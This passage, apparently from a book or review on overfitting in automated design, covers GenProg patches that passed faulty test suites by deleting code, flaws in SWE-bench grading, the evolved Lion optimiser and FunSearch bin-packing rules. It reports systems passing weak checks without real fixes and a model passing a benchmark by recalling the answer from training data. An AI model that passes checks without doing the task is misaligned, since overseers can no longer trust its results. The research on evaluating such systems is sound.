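| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches repaired only two of the 105 defects. The count of deletions includes patches that insert a single "return" or "exit", since these make the program skip the code that follows. Deletion is sometimes the correct repair; Python's developers, for example, fixed one of the defects by removing an "if" statement.

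The other 304 GenProg patches had passed because of faults in the testing software. Of these, 137 were for libtiff, a library for handling images. Most of libtiff's test scripts checked only that a program returned the exit code for success and did not check the image it produced.

The remaining 167 were for PHP. GenProg's testing software marked the tests with a PHP script, which it ran on the patched interpreter. A patch that damaged the interpreter could therefore crash the script, and the testing software could count the crash as a pass.

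Many of the plausible patches did harm. One libtiff defect was a faulty check for numbers too large to store. The patches removed the check, which restored an old security hole that let attackers run code on someone else's machine. Other patches stopped programs from doing ordinary jobs such as decompressing files. The only test in the suites that exercised these features was the one that exposed the bug.

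Some patches were also fragile in the way Thompson's tone detector was. They removed the code that gives a variable its starting value, so the program used whatever happened to be in memory. As a result, it might pass the tests on one machine and fail them on another.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. So on these defects, GenProg's evolutionary search gave no better results than systematic deletion.

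One reason is that the fitness function gave the search little guidance. Most defects had a single failing test, so there was no intermediate score between the original program's and a perfect one. Thompson's search had stalled for a similar reason when its evaluator registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold. RSRepair, which doesn't use evolution, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. Any search that stops at the first candidate to pass a weak test suite risks accepting a wrong patch, so the high rate of wrong patches can't be blamed on evolution in particular.

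### Whether better tests help

Qi and colleagues found that better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. They corrected the testing software, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched wrongly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches.

The better tests rejected bad patches, which is preferable to accepting them, but they could not help when the search was unable to build a correct one. The search space of another system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. GenProg could build only three of those patches.

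A larger search space also contains more wrong patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) counts correct and wrong patches for individual defects. For one libtiff defect, 4,125 patches passed the tests but only two were correct, and someone reading the passing patches in order would have to reject 103 before reaching the first correct one. For one PHP defect, by contrast, only two patches passed and both were correct.

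Generating the missing tests automatically is also hard. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) evaluates two ways of doing so on 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests could change which patch a system produced, but they were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

More encouraging evidence comes from much smaller programs. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used 998 faulty programs that students had written for six tasks in an introductory course. The tasks included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each task had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a program generated most of the other from the instructor's solution. The researchers could therefore give GenProg one suite and hold back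 the other to test its repairs.

GenProg found a patch for about 60% of the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. By definition, every patch passed all the tests used in the search. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%.

These figures are much higher than the five correct patches in 414, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a program that gives the right answer on six of eight tests is still wrong. Comparing each program before and after repair is more practical, and those results were poor. When a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

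Smith and colleagues also varied the quality of the tests by giving the search 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the instructor's suite. Patches evolved with more of the suite did better on the held-out tests. This trend was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it explained only a small part of the variation between patches.

The source of the tests made a bigger difference. Patches evolved on the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches evolved on the generated tests did on the instructor's. This suggests that the instructor's tests guided the search better, though they may simply have been harder to pass. Removing unnecessary changes from the patches did not reduce overfitting.

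The two studies are compatible. In a 20-line program, a good or nearly good patch is often only a few statement changes away, so better tests can guide the search towards it. In a large program, GenProg usually could not reach a correct patch, and with better tests it found no patches at all.

### How GenProg's authors responded

Two of GenProg's developers contributed to the studies that reported these findings. Claire Le Goues, the first author of the 2012 article, co-wrote the study of student programs, and Westley Weimer commented on a draft of Qi and colleagues' paper. According to that paper, the benchmark team knew about the faulty testing software and was correcting it. The PHP problem was partly fixed by then, but the libtiff scripts still checked only that the program finished normally. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's own developers had written those scripts.

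Smith and colleagues offered a partial defence by testing the students' own corrections in the same way. The students never saw the instructor's tests, but they could submit as often as they liked and learn how many they had passed. Their corrections overfitted too, and GenProg's patches were no worse. The students were beginners, so this is a modest standard, but it shows that people also overfit when they use a test score to guide their work.

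Le, Thung and colleagues, again including Le Goues, studied systems that work out a repair by analyzing the program logically instead of trying random changes, and found that these also overfitted.

### What people see when they read a patch

Qi and colleagues' inspection is among the best evidence in these cases that people can recognise a bad design by reading it. For every plausible patch they judged incorrect, they produced a test that it failed. They were building competing repair systems and so had a reason to be harsh, but anyone can check their judgments by running the tests. The benchmark also gave them a corrected version of each program to compare with the patch, which someone deciding whether to accept a new patch usually doesn't have.

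In 2012, Le Goues and colleagues read the patches for their 16 programs without such tests and found them acceptable. Eleven of those programs came from earlier GenProg papers, and Qi and colleagues later judged the patches in those papers incorrect for nine of the 11 defects.

Part of the disagreement was probably about what counts as a repair. In openldap, a directory server, GenProg deleted a loop that handled long message labels. The server could then handle only 127 different labels, but only about 30 are in use, so Le Goues and colleagues considered the patch acceptable. A stricter reader could agree with them about what the patch does and still reject it for removing a feature.

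Other studies asked people for judgements that had little to do with correctness. In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) gave more than 150 participants 40 patches for 32 real defects. The tasks tested how well participants understood the patched code, including the order in which it ran and the values it held. For comparison, Fry and colleagues included human-written patches, some of which had lasted and some of which developers had later withdrawn.

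The machine-made patches were slightly harder to maintain than the human ones. Fry and colleagues found that they became easier to maintain than the human ones when a program added a written explanation to each. The explanations, rather than the code, may account for this change.

The result is less surprising if most of GenProg's patches were deletions, because a missing line is easy to understand. Qi and colleagues object that the GenProg patches were wrong and that nothing in the study shows whether any participant noticed. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people can spot a bad patch. A participant could correctly describe what the cash machine does after line 3 is deleted without having to judge whether that behavior is acceptable for a bank.

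Kim and colleagues (2013) asked which patches developers would accept. Their system, PAR, based its patches on patterns learned from human ones. According to Qi and colleagues, developers in the study found PAR's patches more acceptable than GenProg's on a set of Java bugs. Patches modelled on human work probably look more familiar, and they may also be better, but the study apparently did not check whether either system's patches were correct. Qi and colleagues repeatedly asked for PAR's patches to check them, but never obtained them. They also could not tell how Kim's team had run GenProg, which works on C programs, on Java programs.

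These studies measured understanding and preference, whereas Le, Bao and colleagues (2019) studied correctness directly in *On reliability of patch correctness assessment*. By then researchers were using two methods to decide whether a patch was correct. Some ran an independent test suite and accepted whatever passed. Others read the patches themselves, including those from their own systems. Le and colleagues compared both kinds of label with a reference set they had built for the purpose. This is a better design than checking one method against the other, because a disagreement between a person and a test suite does not by itself show which is wrong.

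The main error in independent testing is accepting faulty repairs. A failed test usually identifies a real fault, but a faulty repair will pass if no test reaches the fault. In the cash machine example, the program with line 3 deleted would still pass a thousand extra tests if they all used withdrawals smaller than the balance.

People can err in either direction when they label patches, and those who label their own system's patches have a motive to be generous. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye and colleagues (2019) collected 638 patches from 14 repair systems and generated random tests from the human patch for each bug, assuming that the human patch behaved correctly. Ten patches that the repair systems' own developers had labelled correct were overfitted. That is at least 1.6% of the patches labelled correct, and more if, as is likely, many of the 638 had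 been labelled incorrect from the start. The figure is also a minimum because random tests miss some faults.

Ye and colleagues warn that the human-written patch may also contain a mistake. Tests generated from it will then fail a patch that avoids the mistake, even though the person who called that patch correct was right.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

Language-model agents have made this second kind of error more important. SWE-bench Verified tests such agents on 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent sees the code and a description of the problem, but not the tests used to grade its patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests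 or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct patch need not have. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the description did not mention that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble with, but the faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the 500. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, so careful reviewers can miss faults in an evaluator as well as in a design.

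These faults also make some passes suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled the required detail from a later release of the software. An agent can therefore pass an unfair test because the answer was in its training data, while a sound patch from another agent fails.

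SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark that OpenAI recommended, has similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the whole set and judges 15% to 24% of its problems unsolvable. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that an OpenAI audit later found such flaws in about 30% of the 731 public problems.

An over-strict test makes an agent's benchmark score too low. It would do more damage in an evolutionary search, because the search would discard the correct patch and breed from whatever passed.

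## The Lion optimiser, found by evolutionary search

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used evolutionary search to find a new optimiser called Lion. GenProg, by contrast, edited existing programs until they passed a few tests. Lion is only a few lines long, so it is easy to read, and other groups have since tested it in conditions that the search did not include.

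An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Training changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. At each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The simplest optimiser multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.002.

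A batch is only a sample of the training data, so its gradients are noisy. AdamW, the standard optimiser, smooths them by keeping a running average of each weight's gradient. It also keeps a running average of the squared gradient and divides the first average by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign therefore moves less than one whose gradient is steady. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

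### A search that started from AdamW

Chen and colleagues wrote AdamW as a program of nine short statements and filled a population of 1,000 with copies of it. In each cycle, the search drew two programs at random, copied the better one, mutated the copy and discarded the oldest program in the population. A mutation inserted a random statement, deleted one, or changed one input of a statement. The statements could use more than 40 mathematical functions. The search made its changes at random, whereas in AlphaEvolve a language model rewrites the code.

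Starting from AdamW mattered because good optimisers are rare among possible programs. Chen and colleagues tried more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was significantly worse than AdamW.

Each program's fitness was the validation performance of a network it trained in a small job, called a proxy task. One task trained a three-layer image classifier on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Another trained a two-layer language model on LM1B, a collection of text. Both used batches of 64 examples. One evaluation took up to 20 minutes on one Google TPU V2 chip.

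A search ran on 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Almost 90% of them did the same calculation as an earlier program, so the software reused the earlier score and trained networks with only the other 20,000 to 30,000. The researchers ran five searches and then another round starting from the best program so far, using about 3,000 chip-days in total. As a check, they also tried adjusting only AdamW's constants, with four times as much computing. The full search still reached significantly higher fitness, so its gains did not come only from better settings for AdamW.

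### When higher fitness stopped helping

Training the networks people wanted to use could take more than 10,000 times as much computing as a proxy task, so Chen and colleagues tested programs from the searches on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At some point in a search, performance on the larger task began to fall while fitness kept rising. They call this meta-overfitting. It is overfitting in the sense used throughout these cases, with the proxy tasks as the design conditions.

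Overfitting to the proxy task began about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another. Across 50 searches, half overfitted early, and a long tail did so much later. The later overfitting began, the better the best program tended to do on the larger task. Searches were more likely to find programs that were better at preventing networks from overfitting their training data when the proxy task had less of it.

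To choose among the promising programs, the researchers retested them on progressively larger tasks. In their example, a program has to beat the baseline on a task ten times the size of the proxy before moving on to a task 100 times the size. Suppose 100 programs enter and 10 pass the first stage. The two stages take as much compute as 100 × 10 + 10 × 100 = 2,000 proxy evaluations, while testing all 100 programs on the largest task would take as much as 10,000. However, the first stage would reject a program that is mediocre at ten times the size but excellent at 100 times.

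These retests helped to choose the winner, so they were no longer held-out tests. The researchers' later experiments with full-sized networks are closer to held-out tests. The ImageNet results mainly test whether Lion works at a larger scale, because the image proxy already used ImageNet photographs. The results on other kinds of task are better evidence of generalisation.

### From 21 statements to six

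Software cut the winning program from 21 statements to 12 by tracing which ones affected the output. People then removed a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step overwrote, and two operations on the gradient that made no difference to quality. They also noticed that three statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. For −0.3 this gives 0.09, then 0.3, then −1. The three statements only find the number's sign, so one "sign" function could replace them.

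The last simplification changed the program slightly. The evolved program updated its memory of past gradients in two statements, using the constants 0.9 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues describe these as equivalent to one running average that keeps about 0.99 of its old value at each step. That is correct if 1.109 is rounded to 1.1, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, but the unrounded product is 0.998. The evolved program's memory therefore covered roughly 560 steps, compared with about 100 in the published version. In this respect Lion is partly a human design, and its later results were obtained with the edited version.

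In the published rule, *w* is a weight, *g* its gradient, *m* the memory, *η* the learning rate and *λ* the strength of weight decay:

*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

new *w* = *w* − *η*(sign(*c*) + *λw*)

new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Take two weights, one with an unsteady gradient and one with a steady gradient, and ignore weight decay for the moment. Lion's learning rate is 0.0001 and AdamW's is 0.001, a typical ratio. For simplicity, both optimisers start with the same memory:

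| | Unsteady gradient | Steady gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Memory *m* | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| New gradient *g* | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mixture *c* | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| Typical size of recent gradients | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| AdamW lowers the weight by | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Lion lowers the weight by | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

AdamW divides *c* by the typical size, which gives 0.2 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so it moves the second five times as far. Lion moves both by the same amount. If the first weight is 0.5 and *λ* is 1, weight decay subtracts another 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, and the weight ends at 0.49985. Lion's memory for that weight becomes 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0188.

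Lion stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. For one image classifier, this cut the number of chips needed from 16 to 8. Earlier hand-made optimisers had also taken the sign, but Lion is new in mixing in the new gradient at one rate when setting the direction of a step and at another when updating the stored number. When Chen and colleagues used a single rate for both, accuracy on a small image classifier fell from 79.46% to about 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.89%.

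### The reported gains and limits

The gains varied a great deal between tasks. The baseline was AdamW except in the fourth row, where it was Adafactor, a similar optimiser that uses less memory:

| Task | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same with strongly altered training images | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ImageNet, older type of network (ResNet-50) | 76.34% | 76.45% |
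| ImageNet, image-and-text model with no ImageNet training examples | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Image generation, FID (distance from real images, lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |

On two modest text datasets, Lion matched AdamW's performance 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and the speed-up tended to grow with model size. But when the researchers trained models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on a much larger dataset, they saw no difference in how well the models predicted text, although those trained with Lion did slightly better on average on language tasks.

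"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms", the paper that introduced Lion, reports that Lion's advantage over AdamW shrinks on massive, high-quality datasets and when the training images are strongly altered. The advantage probably disappears with batches smaller than 64. In the paper's ImageNet experiment, AdamW did best with batches of 256 and Lion with batches of 4,096. With batches of 32,000, Lion reached 77.9% accuracy and AdamW 75.4%.

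Lion therefore did best at batch sizes far from the 64 used in the proxy tasks, whereas a design overfitted to small batches would have done best near 64.

### Benchmarks by other groups

The two largest independent comparisons each trained language models with about a dozen optimisers, including Lion. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time, keeping changes that clearly helped, until no further change did. They compared how much text each optimiser needed to reach a given loss. Lion needed at most about 5% more text than AdamW and sometimes less, but it did worse relative to AdamW as model size increased.

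Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and varied the batch size more widely. They measured batches in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads. Together, the two studies give this picture:

| Study | Weights in model | Tokens per batch | Lion compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million | 16,000 | Worse |
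| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million | 131,000, short runs | Better |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million | 131,000, long runs | Worse, but better with a longer warmup |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million | 262,000, long runs | At least as good |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million | 1 million | Worse |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 to 520 million | 400,000 or more | Close, but falling behind as models grow |

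(Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero.)

The first four rows support Chen and colleagues' warning about small batches, but the last two fit their results less well. In their tests on modest collections of text, the largest model had 731 million weights, almost the same as Semenov and colleagues' 720 million, and Lion trained it twice as fast as AdamW on one collection. The batches were smaller, at 262,000 tokens, so Lion's better performance with large batches can't explain the better result. But the training text differed, and Chen and colleagues' runs had 125,000 steps, while Semenov and colleagues' had at most 48,000.

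Two smaller studies also tested Lion. *PowerStep* (2026) found Lion close to AdamW on two language models when Lion used a lower learning rate, as Chen and colleagues recommend, though some of the runs on the larger model ended early. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that no optimiser beat a carefully tuned AdamW at generating small pictures of faces. The same study trained models on LM1B, the text used in the language proxy for Lion's search. After a planned change partway through training, training with Lion broke down in two of three runs. These models were of a different kind from those in the proxy, and using the same text evidently did not prevent the breakdowns.

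### How much the baseline's tuning explains

A new optimiser looks better when the old one is poorly tuned. Wen and colleagues took an AdamW recipe used in many papers, changed only the learning rate, and trained a small model up to twice as fast. That matches the largest speed-up Chen and colleagues reported for Lion on language models.

They did, however, tune the learning rate and weight decay for both optimisers. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, also lists warmup, batch size and several other settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline. Batch size may have mattered most on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues trained their image transformers with batches of 4,096, which was the best size for Lion in their experiment, while AdamW did best with 256. Comparing each optimiser at its best batch size would have been fairer to AdamW, although large batches are often the practical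 choice because they let many chips work at once.

Careless tuning can also hurt Lion. Wen and colleagues found that its best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so a study that used the same value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. In Semenov and colleagues' long runs, Lion did worse than AdamW with the usual warmup of 2,000 steps but better with 8,000.

Even when optimisers are tuned equally, their ranking can change with batch size. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, retuned five optimisers, including Lion, at every batch size they tested. SOAP was best at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but Shampoo beat it at 2 million.

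Under-tuning of the AdamW baseline therefore probably explains much of Lion's early speed-up on language, but none of these studies repeated the original runs with a better-tuned AdamW. Chen and colleagues had also found no gain on large collections of text, so the same result in the independent benchmarks doesn't need this explanation. Those benchmarks mostly trained language models, which leaves Lion's gains on image classification largely untested.

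### What the short rule let people foresee

Lion's update rule moves every weight by the full learning rate at every step, whereas AdamW usually moves it by less, so Lion needs a lower learning rate. Weight decay depends on *η* times *λ*, so a lower *η* needs a higher *λ*. Chen and colleagues recommended both changes, and the benchmarks support them. In *PowerStep*, Lion became unstable at AdamW's learning rate.

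Researchers disagree about how Lion's sign operation relates to noise. Semenov and colleagues say it makes Lion sensitive to noisy gradients, so they expected Lion to do badly with small batches. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) says the operation can filter noise out. Chen and colleagues think it adds noise, and that this helps the network to generalise.

Dang and colleagues give a formula that shows why the question is hard. For a simple optimiser that takes the sign of the latest gradient, with no memory, the average sign is

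erf(*G*√(*B*/2*c*)),

where *G* is the true gradient, *B* the batch size, *c* the variance of the noise in one example and erf the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. Suppose *G* is 0.01 and *c* is 1. With a batch of 64, the average sign is 0.06, so the optimiser picks the right direction 53% of the time. With a batch of 4,096, the average is 0.48 and it is right 74% of the time.

Large batches may have little advantage over small ones when both use the same amount of data. Together, 64 small batches use as much data as one large batch, and they produce a net movement of about 4 steps in the right direction, with a random scatter of about 8. The single large batch produces a net movement of 0.48 steps with a scatter of 0.88. The ratio of movement to scatter is nearly the same, so lowering the learning rate for small batches could make up for most of the noise. The formula also doesn't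 show how AdamW would do on the same gradients. Chen and colleagues investigated the effect of batch size by training networks at different batch sizes.

The effect of model size was even harder to predict from the rule, which treats each weight separately and does not depend on how many there are. Chen and colleagues' measurements on modest collections of text suggested that Lion's advantage would grow with model size, but in later benchmarks it shrank. Even an engineer who knew exactly what Lion does to every weight could not have predicted this without training larger models.

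## Heuristics and programs evolved with language models

The search that produced Lion changed programs at random. Since 2023, many researchers have used a language model to write the changes instead. A model trained on a lot of code mostly writes programs that run, and it can make a change in one step that would take many lucky random steps. The search still uses an evaluator to select which programs to keep.

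Google DeepMind's FunSearch made the approach widely known. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it works. The user supplies a scoring program and usually a skeleton, which is a working program with one important function left to evolve. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It draws two programs from its database, favouring high scores and short code.
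2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, followed by the first line of an unwritten version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. Programs that run too long or give invalid output are discarded, and the rest go into the database.

FunSearch divides its database of programs into several separate populations. It periodically empties the worse half of these populations and restarts each with a copy of a good program from the surviving half. The published results took about a million samples from the model. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and applies the same kind of loop to a wider range of problems.

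One of FunSearch's main results is a program that builds a cap set of 512 points, the largest known in eight dimensions at the time. A cap set is a set of points, each with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. A computer can check all 22 million groups of three points in this cap set, and the answer will never change, so robustness is a concern only for results such as heuristics, rules of thumb that have to make decisions about inputs that did not exist when the search ended. FunSearch also evolved heuristics for packing, which other researchers have since tested thoroughly.

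### Packing items as they arrive

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. The bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. The best-known rule, Best-Fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. First-Fit uses the first bin that has room.

For one search, the fitness came from 20 random instances, each a list of 120 items with sizes between 20 and 100, to be packed into bins of capacity 150. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, analyse the rule that FunSearch produced. It scores each bin by the space that would remain after adding the item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score:

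| Space that would remain | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so the rule never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. Suppose one bin has 75 units of space left and an item of size 60 arrives. Best-Fit puts the item in that bin and leaves a gap of 15, which no later item can fill because the smallest has size 20. The evolved rule opens a new bin instead. If an item of size 70 comes next, the rule puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of only 5.

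Keeping bins open helps only if enough items arrive later to fill them. Herrmann and Pallez found that Best-Fit was better on average when there were fewer than 90 items.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, ran the rule on four standard sets of instances with the same range of item sizes. The number of items rises from OR1 to OR4. The figures are the percentage of bins used above a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin:

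| Rule | OR1 (120 items) | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Fit | 6.42 | 6.45 | 5.74 | 5.23 |
| Best-Fit | 5.81 | 6.06 | 5.37 | 4.94 |
| FunSearch's rule | 5.30 | 4.19 | 3.11 | 2.47 |

Instances like those in OR1 and OR2 were used in developing the evolved rules, so OR3 and OR4 are the cleaner tests. The rule did best on them, and its lead over Best-Fit grew from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The rule did generalise to larger instances, but longer lists of items also suit it.

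FunSearch evolved a second bin-packing rule on five instances of 5,000 items, with bins of capacity 100 and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution that gave mostly medium-sized items. On instances of 10,000 items from the same distribution, the evolved rule exceeded the lower bound on the number of bins by 0.37%, and Best-Fit exceeded it by 4.00%. Such an instance needs about 4,000 bins, so the evolved rule used about 15 extra bins and Best-Fit about 160.

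### The same rules on other kinds of instance

Sim and colleagues then tested these two rules, three other evolved rules and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 collections. Capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million, and item sizes varied as widely.

Best-Fit was the best rule overall. On average it used 5.85% more bins than the lower bound, and it did best on all but two of the collections. FunSearch's first rule came second overall, although it was not the sole best rule on any collection. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on every collection, including one with item sizes from another Weibull distribution, and on average used 113% more bins than the lower bound.

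The first rule's thresholds, fixed at 7 and 21, suggest why it held up. They matter when a bin holds 150 but rarely apply when it holds 10,000. At the larger capacity, nearly every bin with room scores 0.99, and the item goes into the first of them. Far from its design conditions, the evolved rule therefore turns into First-Fit, which performs reasonably well in almost any setting.

The Weibull rule has no such fallback. Its score for a bin begins with

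(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³,

where *s* is the size of the item, *b* the space left in the bin and *c* the largest space left in any bin. The program then reverses the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly, and subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

This formula depends on the units of measurement. Measuring everything in millimetres instead of metres doesn't change a packing problem, but it multiplies the first term by 1,000, divides the third by 1,000, and leaves the second unchanged. A formula balanced for bins of capacity 100 may therefore be badly unbalanced for bins of capacity 10,000. This can't be the whole explanation, since the collection with the other Weibull distribution also used a capacity of 100.

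Sim and colleagues tested whether better constants would help by using a standard tuning program to adjust the numbers in four of the evolved rules. They tuned each rule on five fresh instances from the distribution on which it had evolved. Performance changed by between −2.5% and +0.9% across the 12 collections, so poorly chosen constants were not the problem. Tuning also worsened some results on the kind of instances the rules had evolved on, evidently because five instances were too few. On OR4, the tuned version of FunSearch's first rule exceeded the lower bound by 5.16%, which was worse than Best-Fit and twice as much as the untuned version.

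They also used an evolutionary search to generate instances on which one rule beats all the others, with item sizes between 20 and 100. FunSearch's first rule came within 1% of the winner on 20% of the instances made for other rules, compared with 12% for Best-Fit. It therefore kept its advantage over Best-Fit within its own range of item sizes, even when the order of the items was chosen to favour another rule. The Weibull rule came within 10% of the winner on only 6% of the instances made for other rules.

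### Evolving hard instances alongside the rules

A search can also generate difficult instances while the rules are still evolving. Thompson suggested something similar for circuits, with a second population made up of faults. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, apply the idea to packing. Their stated objective is

max over *h* of min over *s* in *B* of score(*h*, *s*),

where *h* is a rule, *s* is an instance, and *B* contains every instance within a distance *ε* of one of the training instances. The distance measures how much the distributions of item sizes differ. This is the worst-case objective from the amplifier example, with a limit on how unusual the conditions can be.

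A language model evolves the rules much as in FunSearch. Every five generations, a small evolutionary search without a language model looks for an instance in *B* on which the current best rule does badly. It builds candidates by blending nine basic distributions, such as one with mostly small items and one with two peaks. The program adds the worst instance from this search to the test set and rescores every rule.

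In practice, RAISE averages a rule's scores over the test set instead of taking the minimum. Liu and colleagues explain that the minimum made selection unstable, because a single outlying instance could decide it. Suppose rule A wastes 2%, 2%, 2% and 9% of bins on four instances, and rule B wastes 5%, 5%, 5% and 8%. B has the better worst case, at 8% against 9%. If the program then adds an instance on which A wastes 3% and B wastes 10%, A has the better worst case, at 9% against 10%. A's average is well below B's both times. However, a rule can still do very badly on one hard instance if it does well on the rest, so RAISE does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

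The search began with five Weibull instances, and Liu and colleagues tested the finished rules on five other distributions. The table gives the percentage of bins above the lower bound for 5,000 items and a capacity of 200. EoH is an earlier system that evolves rules on a fixed set of instances:

| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
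| Best-Fit | 1.717 | 2.803 | 1.914 | 0.300 | 3.006 | 1.948 |
| EoH | 5.182 | 6.308 | 1.321 | 5.303 | 5.765 | 4.776 |
| RAISE, *ε* = 0.001 | 3.814 | 4.225 | 0.822 | 3.435 | 1.997 | 2.859 |
| RAISE, *ε* = 0.002 | 1.954 | 2.914 | 1.253 | 0.314 | 1.919 | 1.671 |
| RAISE, *ε* = 0.005 | 2.785 | 3.402 | 1.011 | 0.273 | 2.636 | 2.021 |
| RAISE, *ε* = 0.010 | 1.670 | 2.763 | 2.062 | 0.354 | 2.803 | 1.930 |

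All four RAISE rules were much more robust than EoH's, but only two beat Best-Fit on average. Liu and colleagues compared the four values of *ε* on the same shifted distributions used for the final results, so the best figure, 1.671, probably looks better partly because they chose *ε* after seeing those results. Over all 12 combinations of capacity and number of items, RAISE with *ε* = 0.002 averaged 1.95% and Best-Fit about 2.10%. With only 1,000 items, Best-Fit was still better at three of the four capacities.

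The paper also claims that earlier methods get up to 19 times worse when the distribution shifts. This figure compares EoH's 5.303 with RAISE's 0.273 on the exponential distribution, not EoH's rule with its own performance on Weibull instances. Best-Fit, which needs no search, scored 0.300 on the exponential distribution.

Adding hard instances within *ε* of the training set lowered the average waste from 3.60% to 1.95%. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that pulls the hard instances back within this limit, the average waste rose to 5.96%, which was worse than using no hard instances. The rules had adapted to extreme cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

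Ordinary evolved rules are fragile on some problems but not others. Liu and colleagues also evolved rules for assigning jobs to machines and tested them with five distributions of processing times. With ten machines, the jobs finished about 9% sooner under EoH's rule than under the best of three classical rules. RAISE improved on EoH by only about 0.1%.

### Longer programs and generalisation

The packing rules suggest that people can't judge a program's robustness from its length. The threshold rule is far more robust than FunSearch's Weibull rule, though it has about 25 lines and the Weibull rule has only a few.

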